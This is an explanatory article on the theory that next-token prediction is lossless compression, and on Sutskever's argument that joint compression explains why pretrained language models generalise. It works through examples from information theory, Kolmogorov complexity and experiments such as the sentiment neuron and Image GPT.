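# Compression as an explanation of the general abilities of pretrained language models

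## Prediction, compression and the question pretraining raises

A language model is a program, today almost always a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text. At every position, the training software adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards.

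Base models can translate, program and answer questions, although nothing in this procedure refers to these tasks. They generally get better at them as the loss falls.

In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said he knew of no mathematical guarantee that a model trained on raw text will do well at other tasks. Supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer with every training example, does have a guarantee. If a model makes few errors in training and has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples, it will also make few errors on new examples from the same source. This can explain why a model with low loss on its training text also predicts new text of the same kind, but not why it can produce a good French translation. As Sutskever put it, according to the transcript *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised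 Learning"*, "you optimize one objective but you care about another objective and yet it helps". He also pointed out that every learning method fails on pure random noise, so an explanation has to assume something about the data. The question is still open, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, calls the field's understanding "disproportionately nascent".

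Sutskever's own answer goes by way of lossless compression, the recording of data in fewer bits with nothing lost.

### Loss as code length

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The number of bits needed to encode each token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which gives 1, 2 and 3 bits. The whole text takes 6 bits, and the next-token loss is 2 bits per token. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same total, because the model's probability for the full text is 1/64 and the negative base-2 logarithm of 1/64 is 6. This total is the text's code length, the number of bits needed to record the data exactly with a given predictor.

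Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to turn the text into a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, narrows it at each token to a slice proportional to that token's probability, and stores a binary number that lies in the final slice. The file takes at most two bits more than the summed loss, however long the text. Anyone who has the same model can repeat the narrowing and recover every token.

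A model that cuts its loss on a long text from 2 bits per token to 1.9 therefore shrinks the compressed file by 5 per cent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that the average code length and the training loss are the same formula. Software libraries often compute the loss with natural logarithms, which changes it only by a constant factor. Different models split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has fewer to predict but needs more bits for each. To compare models, Huang and colleagues therefore divide the code length by the number of characters, which gives bits per character. If the three tokens above cover twelve characters, the model compresses them to half a bit per character. The comparison works best on base models, because later training narrows a model to questions and responses and makes it worse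 at predicting arbitrary text.

Training cannot bring the loss to zero, because it can reduce only one of the two parts of the expected code length. That part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits needed because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The other part is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities.

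### From compressors back to predictors

In the same talk, Sutskever said that compressors and predictors correspond one to one. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor, as just described. Converting a compressor into a predictor requires a condition, which Mazor, Morgan and Pass identified in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026). The compressor must be monotone, meaning that whenever one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code also comes before the other's code. Arithmetic coding has this property. Mazor and colleagues proved that a fast monotone compressor whose files average δ bits above the entropy yields a fast next-token predictor whose total loss is also within δ bits of the minimum. Converting a predictor into a compressor adds only the two bits from arithmetic coding.

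Their construction decompresses random coin flips. A text with an L-bit code comes out whenever the first L flips match that code, which happens with probability 2<sup>−L</sup>, so texts with shorter codes come out more often. The loss on each text is therefore no larger than its code length. Finding the probability of a particular next token requires counting the flip sequences that produce texts continuing with that token. The count is feasible because the flip sequences are ordered so that texts with the same beginning occupy one unbroken range, and a binary search can find its two ends.

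The equivalence between prediction and compression can fail badly when the compressor doesn't have to work from left to right. Take a random seed of n bits and stretch it to 2n bits with a pseudorandom generator, a fast function whose output no fast program can tell from noise. Let each document consist of the 2n stretched bits followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed and regenerate the rest, which takes n bits and is optimal. A predictor has to read from left to right, and Mazor and colleagues show that every fast predictor wastes almost n bits on such documents. The example depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. If they do not exist, any efficient compressor can be converted into a predictor with a small added error.

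This matters less than it may seem for the explanation of language models, which only requires that good prediction gives good compression, and that holds without any such condition. However, a short encoding can depend on structure that no fast left-to-right predictor can exploit, so a theorem about ideal compressors does not automatically apply to language models.

### Counting the model

A file of 6 bits is useless to a recipient who lacks the model. Description length therefore counts the bits needed to state the model as well as the bits needed to state the data given that model. Take 1,000 coin flips, of which 900 came up heads. Recording them one by one takes 1,000 bits. A sender can instead use about 10 bits to state the number 900 and about 469 bits to encode the flips using a 90 per cent chance of heads, for a total of about 479. A "model" that contained the whole sequence would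 take 1,000 bits to state and leave no data to encode, so memorising saves nothing. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the model with the smallest total.

For large neural networks, the first part, the size of the model itself, looks prohibitively large. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay about a text-compression contest, gives an example. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text, it has to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings make up for its extra size. Huang and colleagues leave out model size because it becomes negligible over enough data, which is true, but the amount of data needed is very large.

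Prequential coding compresses data without transmitting the network's weights, which are its learned parameters. The sender encodes each item with the model learned from the items before it. The recipient runs the same training procedure on the same items, so it always has an identical model to decode with. Besides the encoded items, the sender has to transmit only the training procedure, which is a short program. For example, suppose the text is seven letters, all A, from an alphabet of A and B, and both sides predict each letter from counts of the letters seen so far, with each count starting at one. The first A gets a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and the last 7/8. The product of all seven probabilities is 1/8, so the message takes 3 bits, while a predictor that never learned would need 7. For a neural network, the corresponding total is the sum of its losses on each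 item before training on it, so a network that learns quickly gives a short code even if it has a trillion parameters.

Kolmogorov complexity allows any program to serve as the description of a string. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Li's lecture slides from Tsinghua University, *Understanding the Behaviors of LLMs*, illustrate this with three strings. The first repeats "ab", and a one-line program can print it at any length. The second is a jumble of letters and digits, and there is probably no shorter way to describe it than to quote it in full. The third begins 31415926 and looks just as disorderly, but a short program can produce it by computing the digits of pi.

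No practical compressor can beat K(x) by more than a fixed amount. A zip file bundled with the unzipping program is a program that prints the original, so K(x) is at most the length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor, plus a constant. Because K(x) allows any program, no algorithm can compute it for every string. Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Compression works on text because text is very different from a typical string, and Sutskever's noise example shows why this assumption about the data is needed.

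Conditional complexity, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Let x be a million random digits and y the same digits in reverse order. A program that outputs y without x must be about as long as the digits themselves, but a program given x only needs a short instruction to print x backwards. Sutskever builds his formal argument on this quantity, with the pretraining text as x and the task as y.

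### Ancestry

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is. Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69 per cent. Shannon then wrote out the passage with a dash in place of each correctly guessed letter. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the original from this version, so the dashes and remaining letters together encoded the passage. From further experiments, in which the guesser was shown about 100 preceding letters, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, it would be 4.76 bits.

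In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for prediction that favors short programs. Every program whose output begins with the data seen so far gets a weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. The probability of a continuation is proportional to the total weight of the programs that produce it. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, but Li hypothesizes that modern language models approximate it.

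Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with a compression test, because completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?". The best of the seven programs Mahoney tested reached 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, much worse than Shannon's human guessers. Another program, szip, compressed a whole Thomas Hardy novel to a file about 5 per cent smaller than the combined size of its two halves compressed separately, because what it learned from the first half helped with the second. Mahoney (2000) paired an arithmetic coder with a neural network that learned as it processed the text, which is prequential coding in practice.

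Since 2006 the Hutter Prize, sponsored by Marcus Hutter, has paid for improvements of this kind. Under the current rules on its official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, entrants compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the decompressor counts toward the total size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024, or about 0.89 bits for each byte of the original. The contest has had little visible influence on mainstream AI. Its limits on hardware and its inclusion of program size in the total exclude the large networks that have since become the best predictors of text.

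### The argument in four premises

1. **Training on next-token loss is training to compress.** The summed loss is the code length, so whatever lowers one lowers the other.
2. **The best compression of diverse data uses the structure its parts share.** An encoder that records a common pattern once saves the bits it would otherwise spend on recording it again in each part.
3. **Trained networks come close enough to such compression to acquire that structure.** The ideal compressor is beyond any computer, so this premise depends on what training finds with limited data and computation.
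4. **That structure is what general ability draws on.** A model could also save bits by learning patterns of spelling, layout or style that help with no task anyone sets it.

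## Sutskever's argument from compressing two datasets together

In his 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*, Sutskever traced his main idea to work at OpenAI around 2016. The talk concerns unsupervised learning, which is training on data without labelled answers. Next-token prediction is one example. Sutskever wanted a guarantee for unsupervised learning as solid as the one for supervised learning, and he began by showing that the supervised guarantee can be proved with little mathematics.

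A written account of the talk, *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, reproduces the proof from his slides. Suppose training picks one function from a finite collection of |F| functions, using |S| labelled examples. For any single function, the chance that its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error rate by more than t is at most e<sup>−|S|t²</sup>. The chance that this happens to at least one function in the collection is at most |F| times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every function at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

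test error − training error ≤ √((ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / |S|)

A classifier with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2<sup>16,000</sup> possible settings, so ln |F| is about 11,090. After a million examples, with δ at 1 per cent, the test error is at most 10.5 percentage points above the training error. After 100 million examples, the margin is about 1 point. The bound does not cover a second task, such as translation.

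### Matching distributions

In some settings, unlabelled data does narrow down the answer to a task. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, illustrate this with speech recognition. If a system's transcripts don't read like English, a reader can tell that it works badly without knowing what the speakers said. More generally, given a large set of inputs x and a separate set of outputs y, with no record of which belongs to which, one can look for a function F for which F(x) has the same distribution as y. The correct function must pass this test.

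Wrong functions may also pass the test. If y is half yes and half no, a function that gets every answer backwards matches the distribution. The test becomes informative when the outputs are long and structured. For example, a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another throughout a text, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But English is so predictable, by Shannon's estimates, that a few dozen letters of ciphertext can in principle rule out every key but one.

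Sutskever and colleagues solved simple ciphers with a pair of small networks that shared their middle layers. The two networks learned to reconstruct snippets from two corpora with the same statistics but different symbols, and the shared layers pushed them toward a common representation. The method recovered the whole mapping in fewer than 10,000 updates, both for single characters and for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but it failed on English and Spanish books. In another experiment, images of handwritten digits stood in for the letters of *The Origin of Species*, and the team trained a classifier to produce digit sequences with the same statistics as the text. Matching the statistics alone did not yield an accurate classifier. With four labelled digits, the error was 4.7 per cent, and with only two it was 72 per cent.

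In the talk, Sutskever said that distribution matching is guaranteed to work in the same sense as supervised learning. The 2015 paper makes a more limited claim, because a flexible enough F can turn any distribution into any other, and a match is then no evidence that F gives the right answers. Sutskever and colleagues expected the data to determine F fully when the data has long-range structure and F can make only local changes. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter with another can't rearrange the plot of a story.

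The paper also contains an early form of the compression argument. It describes a model that generates both kinds of data from one set of hidden variables. If the model has limited capacity, whatever the two kinds have in common must go into the hidden variables, because storing a language model twice would waste that capacity.

### Two files on one disk

The slide that Sutskever called the most important of the talk concerns two datasets, X and Y, stored as two files. A compressor C can encode them separately, or it can join them end to end and encode the result. If C is good enough, it will use patterns in X to shorten the code for Y, so that

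C(X) + C(Y) ≥ C(X, Y)

where each term is a size in bits. The gap between the two sides is the shared structure that joint compression has found. Let X be a large body of unlabelled text and Y the data for some task, and there is a mathematical reason for X to help with Y.

The argument depends heavily on the compressor being "good enough". The common program gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for repeats, so joining two large files saves almost no space, even if one is an exact copy of the other. In Mahoney's tests, szip did better on the two halves of the Hardy novel.

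Suppose the best description of each of two corpora consists of 5 megabits of rules and 20 megabits of residue. The rules cover whatever recurs, such as grammar, spelling and common facts, and the residue records everything the rules don't determine. The two corpora share 4 megabits of rules.

| What the compressor encodes | Rules (megabits) | Residue (megabits) | Total (megabits) |
|---|---|---|---|
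| X and Y separately | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| X and Y jointly | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Y alone | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Y with X already available | 1 | 20 | 21 |

If Y is encrypted with a substitution cipher, a compressor that compares only letter sequences can no longer find much in common between the files. A better compressor can state the key once and keep using the shared rules. Specifying one of 26! keys takes log<sub>2</sub>(26!), or about 88 bits, so the joint code grows from 46 megabits to 46 megabits plus 88 bits. Joint compression therefore includes distribution matching as a special case, because finding a simple function that links two datasets saves more bits than it takes to state the function.

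The link between two languages takes more bits to describe. A dictionary that pairs 50,000 words of one language one to one with 50,000 words of another takes about 0.7 megabits. Including it would still reduce the total compressed size if it let the two corpora share 4 megabits of common rules, but not if the corpora were so small that sharing rules saved less than the dictionary added. Real languages also don't correspond word for word, so the link between them is even longer.

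The shared part is small beside the residue, which takes up 40 of the 46 megabits. If each corpus has 10 million characters, finding all the shared structure lowers the average from 2.5 bits per character to 2.3. With a hundred times as much text and the same rules, the residue grows to 4,000 megabits, and sharing saves 4 megabits out of 4,010, or 0.1 per cent. Each corpus is then large enough that stating all its rules saves bits even without the other corpus. Sharing matters most when Y is short. If a compressor has only a few pages of Y, stating 5 megabits of rules would take more bits than it saves, so the compressor has to predict badly without them. A compressor that also has X can reuse most of the rules already stated for X. The same applies to a new task with only a handful of examples.

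### Regret

Sutskever used regret to turn the thought experiment into a guarantee. Regret is the number of extra bits a learner uses compared with the best it could have done. The learner has to encode Y and may consult X. In the example, the best possible code for Y given X takes 21 megabits. A learner that ignores X needs 25 megabits, so its regret is 4 megabits. A learner that finds three quarters of the shared rules needs 22, so its regret is 1.

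Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(Y|X), serves as the standard of comparison. As with the zip file and its unzipping program, any compressor C that uses X to encode Y in |C(Y|X)| bits sets an upper limit on it:

K(Y|X) ≤ |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + a constant

where K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C. No rival can beat the ideal by more than the size of its own program. Sutskever said that anyone who used this ideal compressor could sleep soundly, knowing that nobody else had got more out of the unlabelled data.

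The blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* describes what such a program might look like for image classification. Let X be the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection, without their labels. Let Y be the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Y excludes the pictures themselves because the learner is given them. A program for Y without access to X must contain the weights of an entire network. A program with access to X can instead contain a short instruction to train a network on X, the weights of one small final layer, and a list of corrections for the labels the resulting classifier gets wrong.

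The theorem guarantees low regret, but not that the unlabelled data X is useful. If X is random noise, K(Y|X) is about the same as K(Y), so a learner that ignores X has no regret but also gains nothing. Sutskever acknowledged that you don't know whether your unlabelled data contains the answer or is worthless, only that you have made the most of it. The argument therefore shows that an ideal learner would benefit from web text on a task if the two share structure. It doesn't establish that they do, which requires separate evidence about text and tasks.

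The additive terms, which usually get too little attention, can also weaken the bound. A rival program with all of Y written into it needs no further bits to encode Y. This doesn't violate the bound, because the program itself is at least about as long as K(Y|X), but it makes the bound uninformative. Much shorter programs can also weaken the bound. In the two-corpora example, X saves 4 megabits, or 500 kilobytes. Against a specialised rival whose program is 500 kilobytes long, the theorem permits a deficit as large as that entire saving. The figures also depend on the choice of programming language. As *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes, a string's complexity is trivially small in a language that has the string built in.

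Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain why some such dependence is unavoidable. Consider an unknown function defined on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, whose outputs are also whole numbers in that range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19<sup>16</sup> functions that fit these observations, with equal numbers giving each of the 19 possible values at 0, yet most people would guess that the function maps 0 to 0. A learner has to favour some functions before it sees any data. Past experience can't justify this preference from scratch, because learning which functions to expect raises the same problem.

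Their remedy is to measure program length on a computer that already has access to all the learner's background information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but three words can identify it to a reader who knows where to find a copy. Ebtekar and colleagues study Solomonoff's method, which gives shorter programs more weight, on such a computer. They prove that its regret against any rival predictor is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the background lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the computer. This bound is tighter than K(C) because irrelevant code in the rival no longer raises it. Regret can still be large against a specialized predictor whose code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

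No computer can run the ideal method, as Sutskever acknowledged, and its guarantee does not extend to the methods a computer can run. Ebtekar and colleagues give the standard reason, which is that for any computable predictor there is a sequence in which every bit is the one to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. A second predictor that runs the first and confidently predicts the opposite bit loses almost nothing and takes hardly any longer. Training data is not chosen to defeat the learner in this way, but the example shows that whether any real learner has low regret depends on its data.

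### Why one long file is enough

K(Y|X) has an awkward feature for machine learning. It allows a program to consult the whole of X while it works on Y, and in 2023, Sutskever said, there was no truly good way to condition a network on a dataset of that size. Developers could only train a network on it. Sutskever's way around this was to say that compressing X and Y as one long file does just as well. The reason is an equation known as the symmetry of information, or chain rule:

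K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a logarithmic term

In the example, this equation becomes 46 = 25 + 21. For strings of this length, the logarithmic term is a small multiple of 26 bits. The shortest program for the pair therefore uses K(X) bits for X and almost exactly as many bits for Y as the shortest program that produces Y given X.

Half of the equation is easy to prove. A program that prints X can be joined to one that computes Y from X, with a short note of where the first ends, and the combined program prints both. Sutskever called the other half slightly more tricky and skipped it, but the classical proof only requires counting. Let m be the length of the shortest program for the pair. Running all programs of up to m bits in parallel gives a list of fewer than 2<sup>m+1</sup> pairs. Suppose about 2<sup>j</sup> of these pairs have X as their first member. Given X, about j bits are then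 enough to pick out Y by its place among them. At most about 2<sup>m+1−j</sup> strings can come first in at least that many pairs, and X is one of them, so about m − j bits are enough to pick out X. Together the two descriptions take about m bits, plus a logarithmic amount for stating m and j.

The step from theory to practice is weakest here, because that proof requires running up to 2<sup>m+1</sup> programs, and m is 46 million in the example. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the links between learning, compression and computational difficulty, point out that the chain rule does not hold in general once programs have a time limit. For example, let Y be two random prime numbers of 1,000 bits each and let X be their product. A fast program can print both X and Y from about 2,000 bits by storing the primes and multiplying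 them. With unlimited time, a program could compute Y from X alone. A fast program given only X needs several hundred extra bits to produce Y, because nobody knows how to factor a number of this size on an ordinary computer. For fast programs, describing X and then Y given X therefore takes several hundred bits more than describing them together, whereas the chain rule would allow only a logarithmic difference.

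If the primes come first, this difficulty disappears, because anyone who has them can multiply them. Order makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that prints X and then Y needs only a few more bits to print Y and then X. About 38 minutes into the recording, an audience member objected that order does matter for neural networks. The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* asked, in response, whether ordinary compressors show anything similar. According to the written account of the talk, Sutskever agreed that this dependence on order is the largest gap in the analogy, and attributed it to gradient descent being a weak search method. The ideal compressor searches all programs afresh, while training adjusts one network step by step, so features it learns early tend to persist.

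*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* argues, in a note added in December 2025, that K(Y|X) was an unnecessary detour. It says that an observer who has both datasets should look for the shortest program, of length K(X, Y), that produces everything observed so far. This is tidier, but the conditional form isolates what X contributes to Y, which is what the pretraining puzzle is about. A base model is also trained on X first and is given Y only later, if at all. In prequential coding, the loss on Y after training on X is the practical counterpart of K(Y|X).

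### Training as joint compression

Developers who want a network to compress two datasets, X and Y, together train it on both. The loss is a sum of negative log-probabilities, so adding Y to X just adds terms to the sum. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood, because the parameters that minimise the sum give the data the highest probability. Web text contains translations, program code and exam questions with answers, so for many tasks the training data already includes some of Y.

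The sum leaves out the bits needed to state the parameters, which Sutskever mentioned only in passing and which prequential coding avoids. Parameter count is also the wrong measure of a network's complexity, which in the theory is the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way as the network. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* gives the example of a hundred-layer network whose weights are all zero, which a program of a few characters could replace.

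The last step connects neural networks to the search for short programs. In an earlier talk at MIT, recorded as *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, Sutskever had said that the shortest program that explains the data generalises as well as possible. That program is hard to find because a small edit to a program can change its behaviour completely, so a search gets little guidance from each edit. A neural network is a circuit, and circuits can compute what small programs compute, but a network's behaviour changes gradually as its weights change. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, can therefore search among networks but not among ordinary programs. On this view, a larger network can represent more programs and so comes closer to the ideal compressor, which would explain why models keep improving as they get larger. Whether gradient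 descent actually finds short programs is a separate empirical question.

Sutskever also concluded that engineers find it hard to improve on an existing architecture because the old one can usually simulate the new one with little overhead. He named one exception, recurrent networks, which process a text in order and store all the information they keep from it in a state of fixed size. This bottleneck prevents them from simulating a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which can access every earlier token. He guessed that a recurrent network with a very large state might have done as well as a Transformer.

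### Reviews and pixels

The "sentiment neuron" result dates from the period when Sutskever was forming these ideas. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. After a month on four graphics processors, it reached 1.12 bits per byte. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier to tell from its internal state whether a sentence was positive or negative. On film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank benchmark, the classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat every earlier result.

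Nearly all of this information was in a single unit. On a collection of longer film reviews, a threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30 per cent correctly, against 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the team fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, the reviews were mostly favourable or unfavourable, respectively. Nobody had given the network any sentiment labels. A reviewer's opinion affects word choice throughout a review, so tracking it helps a network predict the words, as the compression argument would suggest.

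The same network did worse the further a task was from product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, increasing the number of labels ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by only a little over 1 per cent, to 95.22 per cent. This was slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that used counts of words and phrases. On a test of how closely two sentences from picture and video descriptions are related in meaning, the network's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.86 for an older model trained on books. Radford and colleagues attributed these results to the narrow training text. In terms of Sutskever's argument, X shared less structure with these versions of Y.

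Sutskever conceded in the talk that the GPT models are a weak test of the theory, because their behavior has a simpler explanation. They learn what text tends to follow other text on the internet, and a document that has started to repeat a pattern will probably continue it. He therefore turned to images, where it is much less obvious that predicting the next pixel should teach a network anything useful.

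His example was Image GPT, an OpenAI project from 2020. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues shrank pictures to between 32 and 64 pixels a side, reduced the colours to 512, and laid the pixels out row by row in one sequence. They then trained Transformers to predict each pixel from those before it, without building in any information about the pictures' two-dimensional structure. As in the sentiment work, they measured what the networks had learned with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network.

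A model with 1.36 billion parameters reached 96.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a linear probe. That beat the 95.3 per cent of SimCLR, a leading method that also learned without labels, and the 94 per cent of a large network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. Fine-tuning all the weights on CIFAR-10 raised the model's accuracy to 99.0 per cent. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, was harder. The largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, got 72.0 per cent with a linear probe, while SimCLR got 76.5 per cent with 375 million parameters.

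The probe's accuracy rose as the loss on new pictures fell, both during training and from smaller models to larger ones. Sutskever's argument depends on this relation, but it didn't hold in its strongest form, because larger models gave better probe results than smaller ones at the same loss. Two models can thus compress pictures equally well and still differ in how useful their representations are, so code length can't be the whole explanation. SimCLR's result on ImageNet also shows that a network can learn useful structure without learning to predict every pixel.

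Sutskever admitted that the theory does not explain why linear probes work. A short code for Y given X requires the network to have information relevant to Y, but the network could hold that information in a form that a linear classifier can't read. He said that the reason must be deep, and that linear representations seemed better in models that predict the next item than in models like BERT, which fill in gaps using the context on both sides. He guessed that a model can often fill a gap from nearby context, while predicting the next pixel sometimes depends on the whole picture so far.

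Image GPT took a lot of computation to train, and Sutskever said OpenAI meant it only as a proof of concept. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that next-pixel prediction had since dropped out of the mainstream. They trained new models, mostly on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and estimated that the best use of a given amount of computation requires over 400 pixels of training data per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for language models. They projected that next-pixel models would reach 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations of training. MAE, a method that learns from pictures with parts masked out, reaches comparable accuracy with 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, roughly two thousand times fewer.

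Yan and colleagues also found that the best way to use a fixed compute budget depends on the task. For completing a half-hidden picture, the ideal amount of data grows three to five times faster with the budget than for classification. A developer who tunes a model for the lowest pixel loss will therefore not get the best picture completion. In the ideal theory, one compressor is best for every Y, but with a limited budget a developer has to choose between tasks.

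In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The theorem allows for this because its bound is weak against rivals that start with a lot of relevant information. Ebtekar and colleagues treat evolution as an earlier round of learning that gives people such information. Sutskever's remark is harder to reconcile with the suggestion that large networks already come close to the ideal compressor, unless people start with a very large amount of it.

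## Whether predicting text well requires understanding what it describes

Compressing two bodies of text together saves bits on anything they share, from the layout of a web page to the laws of motion. Advocates of the compression argument expect a good predictor to learn about motion as well as layout. They argue that because text describes people, events and physical things, a program that predicts text well enough must contain a working model of them.

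### Tables and rules

Jack Rae made the general case in "Compression for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a talk at Stanford in February 2023. Rae was then at OpenAI and had previously led DeepMind's research group on large language models. According to the abstract in Fu's announcement (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, Rae's hypothesis goes back more than 70 years and holds that the better a statistical model compresses its source data, the "more fundamental and general capabilities" it learns.

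Addition shows why a short description might generalise better than a long one. A table with the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers has 10<sup>20</sup> rows. The method children learn at school, adding column by column and carrying, fits in a few lines of code and also works for eleven-digit numbers. A program that has stored only the sums in its training text cannot work out a new one.

However, a rule for addition is not always a shorter description than a table of memorised sums. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's model GPT-3, estimates that a network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. The table is therefore shorter for a small body of text. For text the size of the internet, the table becomes far too large, and Gwern suggests that a network trained on enough sums may switch quite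 suddenly to real arithmetic.

Rae's abstract also calls large language models state-of-the-art lossless compressors. This can be true even though the models fill hundreds of gigabytes, because prequential coding leaves the weights out of the message. Suppose a network has 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so its weights take up 200 gigabytes. It trains once through 4 terabytes of text, and its loss averages 0.8 bits per byte over the whole run, which adds up to 400 gigabytes. The training program adds perhaps a megabyte, so the text shrinks to about a tenth of its size. A sender who transmitted the finished weights instead, with a final loss of 0.7 bits per byte, would need 550 gigabytes, 200 for the weights and 350 for the text.

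A low prequential total is also evidence that a large network does more than store its training text. Storing a passage after encoding it saves bits only if the same words appear again. A network that only stored text would predict new text badly, so its total code would be long.

The total compressed size doesn't show which regularities the network found. A network could lower it by learning grammar and stock phrases or recognizing copied paragraphs, as well as by learning physics. In the abstract, Rae expects "persistent limitations" along with new capabilities on the way to optimal compression.

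### The culprit's name

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical paper on how understanding relates to compression, retells Sutskever's best-known example of a demanding prediction. A model has read a whole detective story and must predict the culprit's name. "The butler" is an easy guess, but to do reliably better, the model has to work out who lied, who had a motive and how the facts fit together. Sutskever describes human language as a "projection of the world onto text". He says that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

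The example works only if the model cannot predict the name without understanding the story. Its training data may include the novel or a review that gives away the ending. It may also have learned that crime writers seldom make the most obvious suspect guilty. And some novels withhold the decisive clue, so even a perfect reader could not solve the crime. A fair test would need many stories written after the model's training. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* similarly recommends that compression contests score entrants on their predictions of future text.

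Solving the crime also has very little effect on the loss. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that can't tell them apart loses three bits on the name. Over a novel of 400,000 characters, that is less than 0.00001 bits per character.

In Gwern's essay, such tiny amounts are the heart of the argument, under the slogan "The last bits are deepest". The essay sketches how a model's loss falls during training, with rough figures for each stage:

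| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, and basic punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| How to order words so that sentences start to make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a human guesser | about 0.7 |

Early in training, a model reduces its loss a lot by learning a little. Later, correcting errors that any reader would notice barely reduces it. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Learning which pronoun goes with the name reduces the loss by one bit compared with picking "he" or "she" at random. Over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, and most text offers such a choice much less often. Rarer errors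 have an even smaller effect. If forgetting that someone in a story has died adds 5 bits once in every 50,000 characters, the model's average loss rises by 0.0001 bits per character.

Gwern infers that a model that predicts text nearly as well as people do has already learned the easy regularities, so any further gain has to come from causal reasoning, common sense and insight into people's motives. He also asks how anyone could deny that a model understands text if it predicts every string as well as a person could, including dialogue, exam questions and mathematics lessons.

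This inference has a gap, because the bits that remain at a low loss also include surnames, dates, misspellings and writers' arbitrary choices. A model can keep lowering its loss for a long time by learning more facts. Two models with the same bits per character may have reached that score in quite different ways, one by tracking who is alive in a story and the other by memorizing more surnames.

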